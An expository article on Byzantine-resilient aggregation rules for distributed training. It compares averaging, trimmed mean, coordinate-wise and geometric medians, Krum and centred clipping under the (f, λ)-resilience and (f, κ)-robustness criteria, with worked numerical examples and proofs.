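# Byzantine-resilient aggregation rules and the (f, λ)-resilience criterion: trimmed mean, medians, MDA and MeaMed compared

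## Averaging inputs when some senders are adversarial

Byzantine-resilient aggregation combines many vectors into one when some of them may be arbitrarily wrong. It is mainly used in distributed machine learning, where many computers train a model together and a central server merges their results. The server usually averages the results, but a single faulty or hostile computer can shift that average to any value. An aggregation rule is any function that turns n vectors into one. A resilient rule, such as a median, keeps its output near the average of the honest vectors without information about which vectors are honest.

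### Distributed gradient descent

A model here is a list of d adjustable numbers, its parameters, which form a vector θ. A loss function measures how badly the model does on some data. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its d slopes, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training repeatedly moves θ a short way in the opposite direction. A stochastic gradient is an estimate of the gradient from a small random sample of the data. It is right on average but noisy in any one instance, and it takes much less computation than the full gradient. The learning rate γ scales the length of each step.

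Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, describe the standard arrangement of one trusted server and n computers, the workers. In each round the server sends the current θ to every worker. Worker i computes a stochastic gradient gᵢ and sends it back. The server then averages the n gradients and takes a step:

θ(new) = θ − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

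The next round begins with the new θ. In some versions the workers send momentum, a running average of their past gradients, but the server still has to merge what it receives. If all workers are honest, averaging is a good choice because independent errors partly cancel. The average of n independent, equally noisy gradients has 1/n of the noise variance of a single gradient. The workers also keep their raw data private, since they send only gradients or momentum.

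### The Byzantine fault model

The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which presents a problem about unreliable computer parts as a story. Divisions of a Byzantine army surround a city, and their generals can communicate only by messenger. Some generals are traitors, who may send any message they wish. Lamport later recalled that the generals were originally Albanian, until a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians might object.

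"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (Lamport et al., 1982) requires that all loyal generals settle on the same plan and that a few traitors cannot make them settle on a bad one. Agreement is the harder part, because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. The paper shows that, with unsigned messages, the problem has a solution only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. A single trusted server removes this difficulty, because every worker reports to it and it makes the decision. The server must still combine the reports in a way that prevents a few adversarial workers from causing a bad decision, and the 1982 paper already proposed a majority vote or a median for this.

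In machine learning, a Byzantine worker is one that may send the server any vector. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists software and hardware bugs, poisoned data and hostile participants as possible causes. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's training run for the language model Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 graphics processors, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from processor or memory faults. An interruption halts the run, but a chip that keeps running and returns wrong numbers causes a Byzantine fault in the full sense.

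Analyses usually assume a strong adversary. Up to f of the n workers are Byzantine, and the server does not know which. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, also assume that the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, read all the other workers' vectors before sending their own, and work together. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that real attackers rarely have such powers. An attacker who waits to see the honest updates may miss the upload deadline, and taking over a large share of the devices is expensive. The objection is fair for experiments meant to estimate how dangerous attacks are in practice. It matters less for a mathematical guarantee, because a bound that holds for the worst possible inputs also covers random bugs, without anyone having to predict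 what they will do.

Such systems are now in use, though plain averaging is still the norm. In federated learning, where devices or institutions train a shared model and keep their data local, Chen and colleagues surveyed fourteen software platforms and found that only three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offered a robust aggregation rule. Two recent language models were trained over the internet with open participation, and both runs combined averaging with other safeguards. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) scored the participants' updates and rescaled them relative to their median length before averaging. Avraham and colleagues took a weighted average over 330 contributors' machines and checked each participant's software at admission.

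### How one input controls the average

Suppose each worker sends a single number, and four honest workers send 2, 3, 5 and 6. Their average is 4. A fifth worker is Byzantine and sends x. The average of all five is (16 + x)/5, so the fifth worker can make it equal any target U by sending x = 5U − 16. The median, which is the middle number once all five are in order, stays between 3 and 5 whatever the value of x.

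| Fifth input | Average of all five | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 54 | 14 | 5 |
| 4,984 | 1,000 | 5 |
| −516 | −100 | 3 |

No value of x takes the median outside the interval from 3 to 5. The average has no such limits, and adding honest workers does not supply them; with a thousand workers the Byzantine one has to send a larger number, and that is all. Unequal weights are no help either. Blanchard and colleagues proved that every rule of the form w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ with non-zero weights fails in the same way, because the last worker can send

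xₙ = (U − w₁x₁ − … − wₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁) / wₙ

and the output is then exactly U. The server could protect itself by setting wₙ to zero, but for that it would have to know that worker n is the Byzantine one. In training, an attacker with this much control can point every step uphill, so that the loss grows.

A natural fix is to select the input closest to all the others, for instance the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this rule tolerates one Byzantine worker but fails with two. The sum of squared distances is smallest at the average of all inputs, so the rule picks the input nearest that average, which colluding workers can move. Suppose the same four honest numbers are joined by 484 and 100 from two Byzantine workers. The 484 pulls the average of all six numbers up to (16 + 484 + 100)/6 = 100, so the rule selects the other Byzantine worker's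 input, 100.

If fewer than half of the inputs are Byzantine, the median stays within the range of the honest inputs, even when the Byzantine senders collude. At least half of all inputs lie at or below the median, and at least half lie at or above it. The Byzantine inputs are too few to make up either half, so each half contains at least one honest input.

This property is very hard to keep for vectors. The closest equivalent is an output that always lies in the convex hull of the honest inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević et al., 2026) recalls that this is possible only if f < n/(d+1). For a model with a million parameters, tolerating even one Byzantine worker would take more than a million workers. Practical rules therefore aim for the weaker goal of an output close to the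 honest inputs, which may lie outside their hull.

### Honest mean, diameter and variance

*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) explains that when some workers are Byzantine, minimising the average loss over all workers no longer makes sense, so the goal becomes minimising the average loss of the honest workers. The gradient of that loss is the average of the honest workers' gradients, which is therefore the usual target for the server's aggregate. Learning with Byzantine workers thus becomes largely a statistical problem of estimating a mean from partly corrupted data. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) starts from this connection.

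The five numbers above are n = 5 inputs with d = 1 coordinate each, and at most f = 1 of them is Byzantine. The honest set S contains n − f = 4 inputs: 2, 3, 5 and 6.

- The **honest mean** is the plain average of the inputs in S, here 4.
- The **diameter** of S is the largest distance between any two of its inputs, here 6 − 2 = 4.
- The **variance** of S is the average squared distance of its inputs from their mean, here (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5.

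The same definitions apply in more dimensions, using straight-line distance. If the four honest workers instead send the pairs (2, 0), (3, 4), (5, 4) and (6, 0), then d = 2 and the honest mean is (4, 2). The diameter is the distance from (2, 0) to (5, 4), which is √(9 + 16) = 5. The squared distances from the mean are 8, 5, 5 and 8, so the variance is 6.5. This is the sum of the variances of the two coordinates, 2.5 and 4. Diameters do not add in this way, since each coordinate alone has diameter 4 and the pairs have diameter 5.

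All three quantities depend on knowing S, so the server cannot compute any of them. They serve to analyse a rule from outside.

### Why no rule recovers the honest mean exactly

Suppose five workers send −4, 0, 0, 0 and 4, and one of them may be Byzantine. If the worker that sent 4 is Byzantine, the honest values are −4, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is −1. If the worker that sent −4 is Byzantine, the honest mean is +1. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it must give the same output, and any output is at least 1 away from one of the two means.

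The example is an instance of a construction in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026). If the two extreme inputs are −a and a and the rest are zero, the two possible honest means are −a/(n − f) and a/(n − f), so the error is at least a/(n − f) in one of the cases. Choosing the output at random does not avoid this bound. The output probabilities would be the same in both cases, so the larger of the two expected errors would still be at least a/(n − f).

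An adversarial worker can look honest. Cambus and colleagues base one of their impossibility proofs on faulty workers that follow the protocol exactly but use badly chosen inputs. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes an attack in which every Byzantine worker copies the vector of one honest worker. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original, so the server counts that worker several times.

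A rule that discards outliers can just as easily discard honest inputs. A hospital whose patients have an unusual disease will send an unusual gradient, and the rule will discard it. A median can be far from the honest mean even with no attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of workers split almost equally between +1 and −1. With six workers at −1 and five at +1, the mean is about −0.09 and the median is −1.

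How much damage this ambiguity does depends on how far apart the honest inputs are to begin with, and they differ for two reasons. One is sampling noise, which shrinks when each worker uses a larger sample for its gradient. The other is heterogeneity, the differences between honest workers' gradients that come from their holding different data. Larger samples do nothing about these. Allouah and colleagues measure heterogeneity by a number G such that, for every θ,

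(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G²

where the sum runs over the honest workers, ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of worker i's loss on all of its own data, and ∇L is the average of these gradients. The left-hand side is just the variance defined above, with noise-free gradients as the inputs.

*Robust Distributed Learning* states that no meaningful guarantee is possible without such a limit. The example with −a and a shows why, since the unavoidable error grows in proportion to a. If all the honest inputs are identical, however, they form a majority of equal values, and a suitable rule can return that value exactly. The formal criteria for aggregation rules therefore limit the error to a multiple of the honest inputs' spread, measured by their diameter or variance.

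Even a guarantee of that kind requires an honest majority. If four workers send 0, 0, M and M, with f = 2, either pair may be the honest one. Each pair has zero diameter and variance, so a bound proportional to the spread would require the output to equal the honest pair's mean. That mean could be 0 or M, and any output is at least M/2 away from one of them, however large M is. Results about aggregation rules therefore assume f < n/2.

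## Two criteria for the error: diameter and variance

This kind of guarantee needs a measure of how spread out the honest inputs are. Of the two criteria in current use, (f, λ)-resilience (2022) uses their diameter and (f, κ)-robustness (2023) uses their variance. Both describe an aggregation rule purely as a function of n vectors. Earlier criteria also involved the training run, which made them harder to check and compare.

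### Earlier criteria

Blanchard and colleagues proposed (α, f)-Byzantine resilience in 2017. They assume that the honest workers send independent random vectors from one distribution, whose mean is the true gradient g. The output F of a resilient rule must then meet two conditions, whatever the f Byzantine workers send. On average it must point roughly the same way as g:

⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

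Here E F is the expected output, the angle brackets denote the inner product (positive when two vectors are less than 90° apart), and α is an angle below 90°. The other condition bounds the second, third and fourth moments of the output's length, so that an occasional huge step cannot undo the progress.

A convergence proof needs this, but it is awkward as a property of a rule. Blanchard and colleagues designed a rule called Krum, which returns the single input with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. They could prove it resilient only when the noise in an honest gradient is small compared with the gradient itself. For n = 25 and f = 5, the noise must have a standard deviation of less than about one eleventh of the gradient's length. Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero and the noise usually does not, so the condition eventually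 fails. Larger samples reduce the noise, but if the gradient becomes ten times shorter, each worker needs a hundred times as much data per step to keep the same ratio.

*Phocas* (2018) replaces the criterion on direction with one that bounds the expected squared distance between the output and g. It also covers a harsher attack, in which the corrupted values can belong to different workers in different coordinates. Krum and the plain average both fail under that attack.

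The closest precursor to these criteria is C-averaging agreement, which El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) studied in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*. There, machines exchange vectors directly, without a central server, and each honest machine produces its own output. These outputs must come close to one another, and their average must differ from the mean of the honest inputs by at most C times the diameter of those inputs. The paper proves that collaborative learning is equivalent to this task, so a question about training can be treated as one about estimating a mean. Farhadkhani and colleagues later objected that the accompanying analysis of learning still assumed vanishing noise. They kept the comparison with the diameter and applied it to a single server with a single output.

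### (f, λ)-resilience

An aggregation rule F is (f, λ)-resilient if, for all vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖ ≤ λ · max ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where x̄_S is the mean of S and the maximum runs over all pairs i, j in S. The left-hand side is the error and the maximum is the diameter. The resilience coefficient λ may depend on n, f and d but not on the inputs.

The bound has to hold for every S because any n − f of the inputs might be the honest ones. With n = 25 and f = 5 there are 53,130 such sets, and a single output must satisfy the bound for all of them. In a smaller case, with the earlier honest inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6 and a Byzantine input of 54, the median is 5.

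| Set S | Mean of S | Distance from the median | Diameter of S | Distance ÷ diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2, 3, 5, 54 | 16 | 11 | 52 | 0.21 |
| 2, 3, 6, 54 | 16.25 | 11.25 | 52 | 0.22 |
| 2, 5, 6, 54 | 16.75 | 11.75 | 52 | 0.23 |
| 3, 5, 6, 54 | 17 | 12 | 51 | 0.24 |

For these five numbers, the median satisfies the bound with λ = 0.25. The median is far from the mean of any set that contains 54, but such a set also has a large diameter, so the bound is loose there. A coefficient for the median in general would have to hold for every possible input.

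The guarantee also holds when fewer than f workers are Byzantine, so that more than n − f are honest. The mean of all the honest inputs is the average of the means of their subsets of size n − f. The output is within λ diameters of each of these subset means, so it is within λ diameters of the overall honest mean.

Any honest input lies within one diameter of the honest mean, so a server that could identify one honest worker and copy its vector would achieve λ = 1 without any aggregation. A rule with a larger λ has a weaker guarantee than this.

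Farhadkhani and colleagues stress that one can verify the criterion "off-line", without reference to the learning algorithm. The definition contains no loss function, learning rate or probability distribution, so a proof that a rule satisfies it holds at every step of every training run, even when the gradient is almost zero. Such a proof also holds outside training, and *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) applies the variance-based criterion, which has the same form, to combining the outputs of already trained models.

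If all the inputs in S are identical, the diameter is zero and the rule must return their common value exactly. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this a sanity check and compare it to a majority vote. The check is necessary but not sufficient. A rule that returns the common value whenever n − f inputs agree exactly, and otherwise takes the plain average, passes it. But if one honest worker's number differs from the rest by a billionth, a Byzantine worker can move that rule's output anywhere.

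### The smallest possible λ

No rule has a λ below f/(n − f). Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this with scalar inputs, where n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1.

1. Let S consist of the n − f zeros. Its diameter is 0 and its mean is 0, so the output must be 0.
2. Now let S consist of the f ones and n − 2f of the zeros. Its mean is f/(n − f) and its diameter is 1. The output is still 0, so the error is f/(n − f), and λ must be at least that large.

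With n = 25 and f = 5, the bound is 5/20 = 0.25. It applies in any number of dimensions, since the inputs can be zero in all but one coordinate. Minimum diameter averaging comes within a factor of two of this bound.

As in the earlier example with the pairs 0, 0 and M, M, no λ is possible once f reaches n/2, because S could then contain only ones.

### Rules that fail

The plain average fails the sanity check, because one Byzantine worker can move it anywhere even when all the honest inputs coincide.

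Comparative gradient elimination (CGE) fails less obviously. It averages the n − f shortest vectors, on the assumption that harmful vectors are large. Farhadkhani and colleagues give a counterexample in which all honest workers send the same vector and the Byzantine workers send shorter ones. CGE then keeps every Byzantine vector and discards f honest ones. Suppose three honest workers send 10 and two Byzantine workers send −9. The three shortest vectors are −9, −9 and one of the 10s, and their average is −8/3. The server therefore steps in the opposite direction from the one the honest workers unanimously support. CGE does ensure that its output is no longer than the longest honest vector, but this bound depends on how far the honest vectors are from zero, whereas the criterion concerns how far they are from each other.

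Centred clipping is harder to classify. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced it in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). The server starts from a guess v₀ and repeatedly updates it:

v(new) = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, c/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Each input pulls the estimate towards itself, but the last factor caps each pull at the clipping radius c, so one worker can move the estimate by at most c/n per step.

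Farhadkhani and colleagues leave open whether centred clipping satisfies their criterion under standard assumptions, and treat it as a rule that does not. It fails if the clipping radius c is fixed in advance. Let c = 1, and suppose four honest workers all send 10 while one Byzantine worker sends a very large negative number. When the estimate v is close to 10, the honest workers contribute a total of 4(10 − v)/5 to the next step and the Byzantine worker contributes −1/5. These balance at v = 9.75, and further steps do not bring the estimate any closer to 10. In general the offset is fc/(n − f), even when the honest inputs coincide.

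A radius that shrinks with the honest inputs' spread would remove the offset, but the server would need to know that spread. According to *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, the radius should be proportional to the variance of the updates. Farhadkhani and colleagues report that centred clipping could reach λ = 20√10 · f/n when f < n/9.7, given upper limits on the gradient noise and the initial guess's error. That is about 63f/n, which is below 1 only if fewer than one worker in 63 is Byzantine. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) derives a bound for fixed rather than random inputs, again with a properly chosen radius. The squared error after k steps is at most (9.7α)ᵏ times the squared error of the initial guess, plus 8000α times a bound on the honest variance, where α is the Byzantine share and at most 0.1. At α = 0.1, the first term shrinks by 3%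 per step, so reducing it to a hundredth takes about 150 steps. Neither the 2022 criterion nor the 2023 one allows a term that depends on an initial guess.

None of this makes these rules useless in practice. It means that no single λ covers their worst case.

### (f, κ)-robustness

Allouah and colleagues replaced the diameter with the variance. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f of them,

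‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where the sum runs over the inputs in S. The error is squared because variance is an average of squared distances. The remarks above about every S, independence from training and identical inputs apply unchanged. In the example with 2, 3, 5, 6 and 54, the honest set has squared error 1 and variance 2.5, which gives a ratio of 0.4. The other four sets give at most 144/457.5, or about 0.31.

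The reference point is again κ = 1, which corresponds to the expected squared error of copying a randomly chosen honest worker. That error equals the variance, because the variance is the average squared distance of the honest inputs from their mean.

The diameter depends only on the two inputs that are farthest apart. If nineteen of twenty honest workers send 0 and one sends 1, the diameter is 1 and the variance is 0.0475. If ten send 0 and ten send 1, the workers disagree far more, but the diameter is still 1, while the variance rises to 0.25. A bound based on variance therefore becomes tighter when most honest workers agree, even if one of them has unusual data. Variance also matches the usual measure of heterogeneity, G², so a bound on heterogeneity can be used directly in the definition.

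The variance criterion is also easier to use for rules that handle each coordinate separately because squared errors and variances, unlike diameters, add up over coordinates. If a rule satisfies the inequality with some κ for single numbers, summing over the d coordinates proves it for vectors with the same κ. By contrast, the values of λ that Farhadkhani and colleagues derived for such rules contain an extra factor that grows with n or d.

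The zeros and ones also give a lower bound on κ. The set of zeros has no variance, so the output must be 0. Let S again contain the f ones and n − 2f zeros, and write p = f/(n − f) for the share of ones. The squared error is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

κ ≥ p² / (p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p) = f/(n − 2f)

The two lower bounds behave differently as the Byzantine share rises. For n = 100 they are:

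| f | Lower bound on λ | Lower bound on κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 24.5 |

The bound on λ stays below 1, while the bound on κ grows without limit as f approaches n/2. In the last row, S contains 49 ones and two zeros. The two zeros keep the diameter at 1 but leave very little variance, so the same error is much larger relative to the variance than to the diameter.

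Notation varies between papers, so a coefficient is hard to interpret without its definition. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) uses the criterion of Allouah and colleagues but writes λ for its coefficient. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) keeps the letter κ but leaves out the squaring. Its coefficient for the geometric median is the square root of the 2023 coefficient, so it looks smaller, but the result is no better. Karimireddy and colleagues use another criterion, for random inputs, in their work on bucketing.

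### Converting between the criteria

Every (f, κ)-robust rule is (f, λ)-resilient with λ = √(κ/2), as Allouah and colleagues prove. Write D for the diameter of S and V for its variance. The proof rests on an identity that expresses V through the distances between pairs:

V = (1/(2(n − f)²)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over all (n − f)² ordered pairs in S. To check it, write each difference xᵢ − xⱼ as (xᵢ − x̄_S) − (xⱼ − x̄_S) and expand the square. The cross terms cancel in the sum, because deviations from the mean add up to zero. What remains is 2(n − f) times the sum of squared deviations, which is 2(n − f)²V. No term in the sum exceeds D², so V ≤ D²/2. The squared error is then at most κV ≤ κD²/2, and taking the square root gives the result.

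Allouah and colleagues say that their criterion unifies the earlier definitions. It does in the sense that a finite κ always yields a finite λ, but that λ may be far from the best possible. If n = 1000, f = 10 and a rule has the smallest κ allowed, 10/980, the conversion gives λ ≈ 0.071, about seven times the lower bound of 10/990. The gap arises because the converted λ is proportional to √κ. When f/n is small, the best κ is about f/n, and its square root is much larger. Proving a value of λ directly can therefore be useful even for a rule whose κ is optimal.

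In the other direction, every (f, λ)-resilient rule is (f, κ)-robust with κ = 2(n − f)λ². This takes a short calculation. Let a and b be two inputs in S at distance D from each other. For any point m,

D² = ‖a − b‖² ≤ 2‖a − m‖² + 2‖b − m‖²

With m = x̄_S, this shows that a and b alone contribute at least D²/2 to the sum of squared deviations, so V ≥ D²/(2(n − f)), or D² ≤ 2(n − f)V. The squared error is at most λ²D², so it is at most 2(n − f)λ²V. Farhadkhani and colleagues use the same step in their analysis of training, with a looser factor of 4 instead of 2, and it introduces the number of workers into their convergence bound.

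Converting κ to λ and back weakens the bound from κ to (n − f)κ, because V can lie anywhere from D²/(2(n − f)) to nearly D²/2, and the diameter alone does not determine where. If eighteen of twenty honest workers send 0 and the other two send −1 and 1, then D² = 4 and V = 0.1, the lower end of the range. If instead each of the twenty sends a vector of length 1 along its own coordinate axis, all pairs are equally far apart, with D² = 2 and V = 0.95. For the same diameter, the variance is nineteen times larger in the second case. A conversion that uses only λ has to allow for the first case.

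How much this matters depends on f. For a rule with the ideal λ = f/(n − f), the conversion gives κ = 2f²/(n − f). With n = 100 and f = 1, that is about 0.02, twice the lower bound on κ. With f = 10, it is 2.2, almost eighteen times the lower bound. A good λ is therefore enough to guarantee a good κ when there are one or two Byzantine workers, but when there are many, a good κ has to be proved separately.

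### The exact coefficient κ*

If a rule is (f, κ)-robust for κ = 5, it is also (f, κ)-robust for κ = 6 and for κ = 600. The definition does not assign a rule a unique number. Bareilles and colleagues (2026) therefore define the robustness coefficient κ* as the exact worst-case ratio:

κ*(F) = sup ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / V

The supremum κ*, the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds, is taken over all inputs and all sets S of size n − f. If all inputs in S are equal and the rule returns them, the ratio is 0/0, and the comparison excludes this case by convention. A rule is (f, κ)-robust exactly when κ ≥ κ*. The plain average has κ* = ∞.

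A proof of (f, κ)-robustness therefore shows only that κ* ≤ κ. Examples give lower bounds, because κ* is at least as large as the ratio for any choice of inputs and S. For the median with n = 5 and f = 1, the inputs 2, 3, 5, 6 and 54 show that κ* ≥ 0.4. The inputs −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1 give a stronger bound. Their median is 1, and a set S with two of each value has mean 0 and variance 1, so κ* ≥ 1. The κ that Allouah and colleagues proved for this case is about 7.1, so κ* is between 1 and about 7.1.

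If one rule has a smaller proved κ than another, it may be more robust, or it may only have a better proof. For a slightly modified version of Krum, Allouah and colleagues proved κ = 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) and described their analysis as tight. Bareilles and colleagues lowered the constant from 6 to (√2 + 1)², about 5.83, and concluded that the earlier bound was loose. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Allouah and colleagues had shown that κ for Krum cannot fall below a fixed constant however small f/n becomes, which makes their result tight in order of magnitude. The exact value is still unknown. For n = 100 and f = 10, the new bounds place Krum's κ* between 1.2 and 6.6.

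Bareilles and colleagues also present the first direct proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum averages the m inputs with the best Krum scores instead of returning only the best one. A finite κ already followed from earlier work, since Farhadkhani and colleagues had derived a λ for the same rule, which gives κ = 2(n − f)λ². The direct proof, from 2026, gives a much tighter bound: with n = 100, f = 10 and m = 90, it is about 2.6, compared with about 9.4 from the conversion. The corresponding lower bound is 0.5.

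Bareilles and colleagues leave open the computation of κ* for the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. The published coefficients of these rules are upper bounds.

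## Coordinate-wise median and geometric median

The ordinary median works on single numbers, and there are two common ways to extend it to vectors. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately:

CWMed(x₁, …, xₙ)[k] = median(x₁[k], …, xₙ[k])  for k = 1, …, d

where x[k] is the k-th coordinate of x. The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to the inputs:

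GM(x₁, …, xₙ) = the z that minimises ‖z − x₁‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖

For single numbers, the two rules agree. Moving z slightly to the right increases its distance to every input on the left and decreases its distance to every input on the right by the same amount, so the total distance is smallest at the median. If n is even, every point between the two middle numbers minimises the total, and the usual choice is the midpoint.

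The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can differ in the plane. For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first coordinates are 0, 1 and 0, with median 0. The second coordinates also have median 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0). Its total distance to the inputs is 2. The geometric median is at about (0.21, 0.21), where the total is 1.93.

The coordinate-wise median also depends on the choice of axes. If the axes turn by 45° and the three points stay where they are, the median moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The geometric median does not change under rotation (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time*, 2016). This difference matters little in training, because the axes are the model's parameters and nobody rotates them. In the plane, the coordinate-wise median's total distance to the points is at most √2 times the minimum. *The Exact Approximation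 Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) starts from this factor to study rotated axes.

With three or more coordinates, the coordinate-wise median can lie outside the convex hull of the inputs. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), which is not in the triangle they span. The geometric median always lies in the convex hull of all the inputs, including the Byzantine ones.

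Treating coordinates separately can also hide an unusual combination of values. *RoPoLL* (2026), which combines the scores of several language models acting as judges, gives the example of a corrupted score vector whose entries all lie in the normal range from 0 to 5. The coordinate-wise median uses each entry separately, and none is unusual on its own, whereas the geometric median uses the distance between whole vectors. Neither rule requires knowing f, and both work for any f < n/2.

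### Computing the geometric median

A server can compute the coordinate-wise median of n vectors, each with d coordinates, in time proportional to nd, because it can find the median of n numbers in time proportional to n. The plain average also takes time proportional to nd.

The geometric median has no general formula. Cohen and colleagues recount that Fermat posed the problem for three points in the early 1600s and that Torricelli solved it with ruler and compass. Bajaj later showed that even for five points no expression in roots gives the answer. Servers therefore approximate it, usually with an algorithm that Weiszfeld published in 1937. It rests on a balance condition. At the geometric median, unless it coincides with an input, the unit vectors pointing to the n inputs add up to zero:

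Σ (xᵢ − z)/‖xᵢ − z‖ = 0

Solving for z while holding the distances fixed gives a weighted average, which the algorithm computes repeatedly:

z(new) = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ,  with wᵢ = 1/‖xᵢ − z‖

Distant inputs get small weights. If the iteration starts at the mean of the three points above, (0.333, 0.333), both coordinates fall to 0.279, then 0.253, then 0.238, and converge to 0.211. Each step takes time proportional to nd.

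If z lands on an input, the formula divides by zero. *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) cites a proof by Kuhn that the algorithm converges from all but countably many starting points. The minimiser is unique unless the inputs lie on one line. According to *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025), convergence can be slow when the geometric median lies on or very near an input, but this is rare in practice. *On the Robust PCA and Weiszfeld's Algorithm* (2019) mentions a proven rate that holds from the first step, but it is sublinear, so each further digit of accuracy takes many more steps than the last.

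Cohen and colleagues gave an algorithm guaranteed to find a point whose total distance to the inputs is within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. It runs in time O(nd log³(n/ε)), only slightly more than it takes to read the inputs. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* (2023) says the algorithm is very complicated to implement and has no known numerical results, so Weiszfeld's algorithm remains the practical choice.

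A fixed relative tolerance ε is not safe against Byzantine inputs. Suppose 20 honest workers send 0 and 5 Byzantine workers send 1,000,000. The smallest total distance is 5,000,000, at the point 0. Moving one unit towards the Byzantine inputs adds 20 − 5 = 15 to the total. An algorithm that may stop within 0.1% (5,000) of the minimum can therefore return 5,000/15 ≈ 333, even though every honest worker sent 0. The tolerance has to shrink as the largest input grows. The coefficients below are for the exact geometric median.

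### The 2022 bound for the coordinate-wise median

Farhadkhani and colleagues first bound the error in a single coordinate. Let m be the median of all n numbers, let a and b be the smallest and largest numbers in S, and let w = b − a.

1. At least n/2 of all inputs are m or larger. At most f of these lie outside S, so S contains at least n/2 − f of them.
2. In particular m ≤ b, so a ≥ m − w. The remaining members of S, of which there are at most n/2, are therefore at least m − w.
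3. The mean of S is then at least ((n/2 − f)·m + (n/2)·(m − w))/(n − f), which equals m − nw/(2(n − f)).

By symmetry, the mean is at most m + nw/(2(n − f)). So for single numbers, the median has λ = n/(2(n − f)), which is slightly more than 1/2 when f is small.

For vectors, let w₁, …, w_d be the ranges of S in the d coordinates. Squaring and adding the coordinate errors gives

‖CWMed − x̄_S‖ ≤ n/(2(n − f)) · √(w₁² + … + w_d²)

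The square root is the diagonal of the smallest box that contains S and has its sides parallel to the axes. The criterion allows only the diameter D of S on the right-hand side, so the proof needs a limit on how much longer the diagonal can be. El-Mhamdi and colleagues supplied it in a lemma:

√(w₁² + … + w_d²) ≤ Δ · D,  where Δ = min(2√(n − f), √d)

The part with √d holds because two inputs that differ by w_k in one coordinate are at least w_k apart. Each w_k is therefore at most D, and the sum of their squares is at most dD².

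For the other part, pick any input x₁ in S as a reference point. In coordinate k, the two extreme inputs are w_k apart, so at least one of them differs from x₁ by w_k/2 or more. Hence w_k² is at most 4 times the largest squared difference from x₁ in that coordinate, and so at most 4 times the sum of all these squared differences. Adding over the coordinates turns the squared differences into squared distances:

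w₁² + … + w_d² ≤ 4 · Σ ‖xᵢ − x₁‖² ≤ 4(n − f)D²

Together the two steps give the 2022 result, λ = nΔ/(2(n − f)). Models usually have far more parameters than there are workers, so Δ is normally 2√(n − f). With n = 25 and f = 5, this gives Δ ≈ 8.9 and λ ≈ 5.6, which is much weaker than the λ = 1 achieved by copying one honest worker. The same Δ appears in the 2022 bounds for the trimmed mean and for MeaMed, which starts from the median.

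The diagonal can be this much longer than the diameter, up to a constant factor. In the earlier example of twenty honest workers whose vectors of length 1 lie along different axes, the diameter is √2 ≈ 1.4 and the diagonal is √20 ≈ 4.5. In every coordinate 19 of the 20 honest values are 0, so with five Byzantine workers the median is the zero vector. Its distance from the honest mean is 0.22, far below the error of about 7.9 that the bound λD allows.

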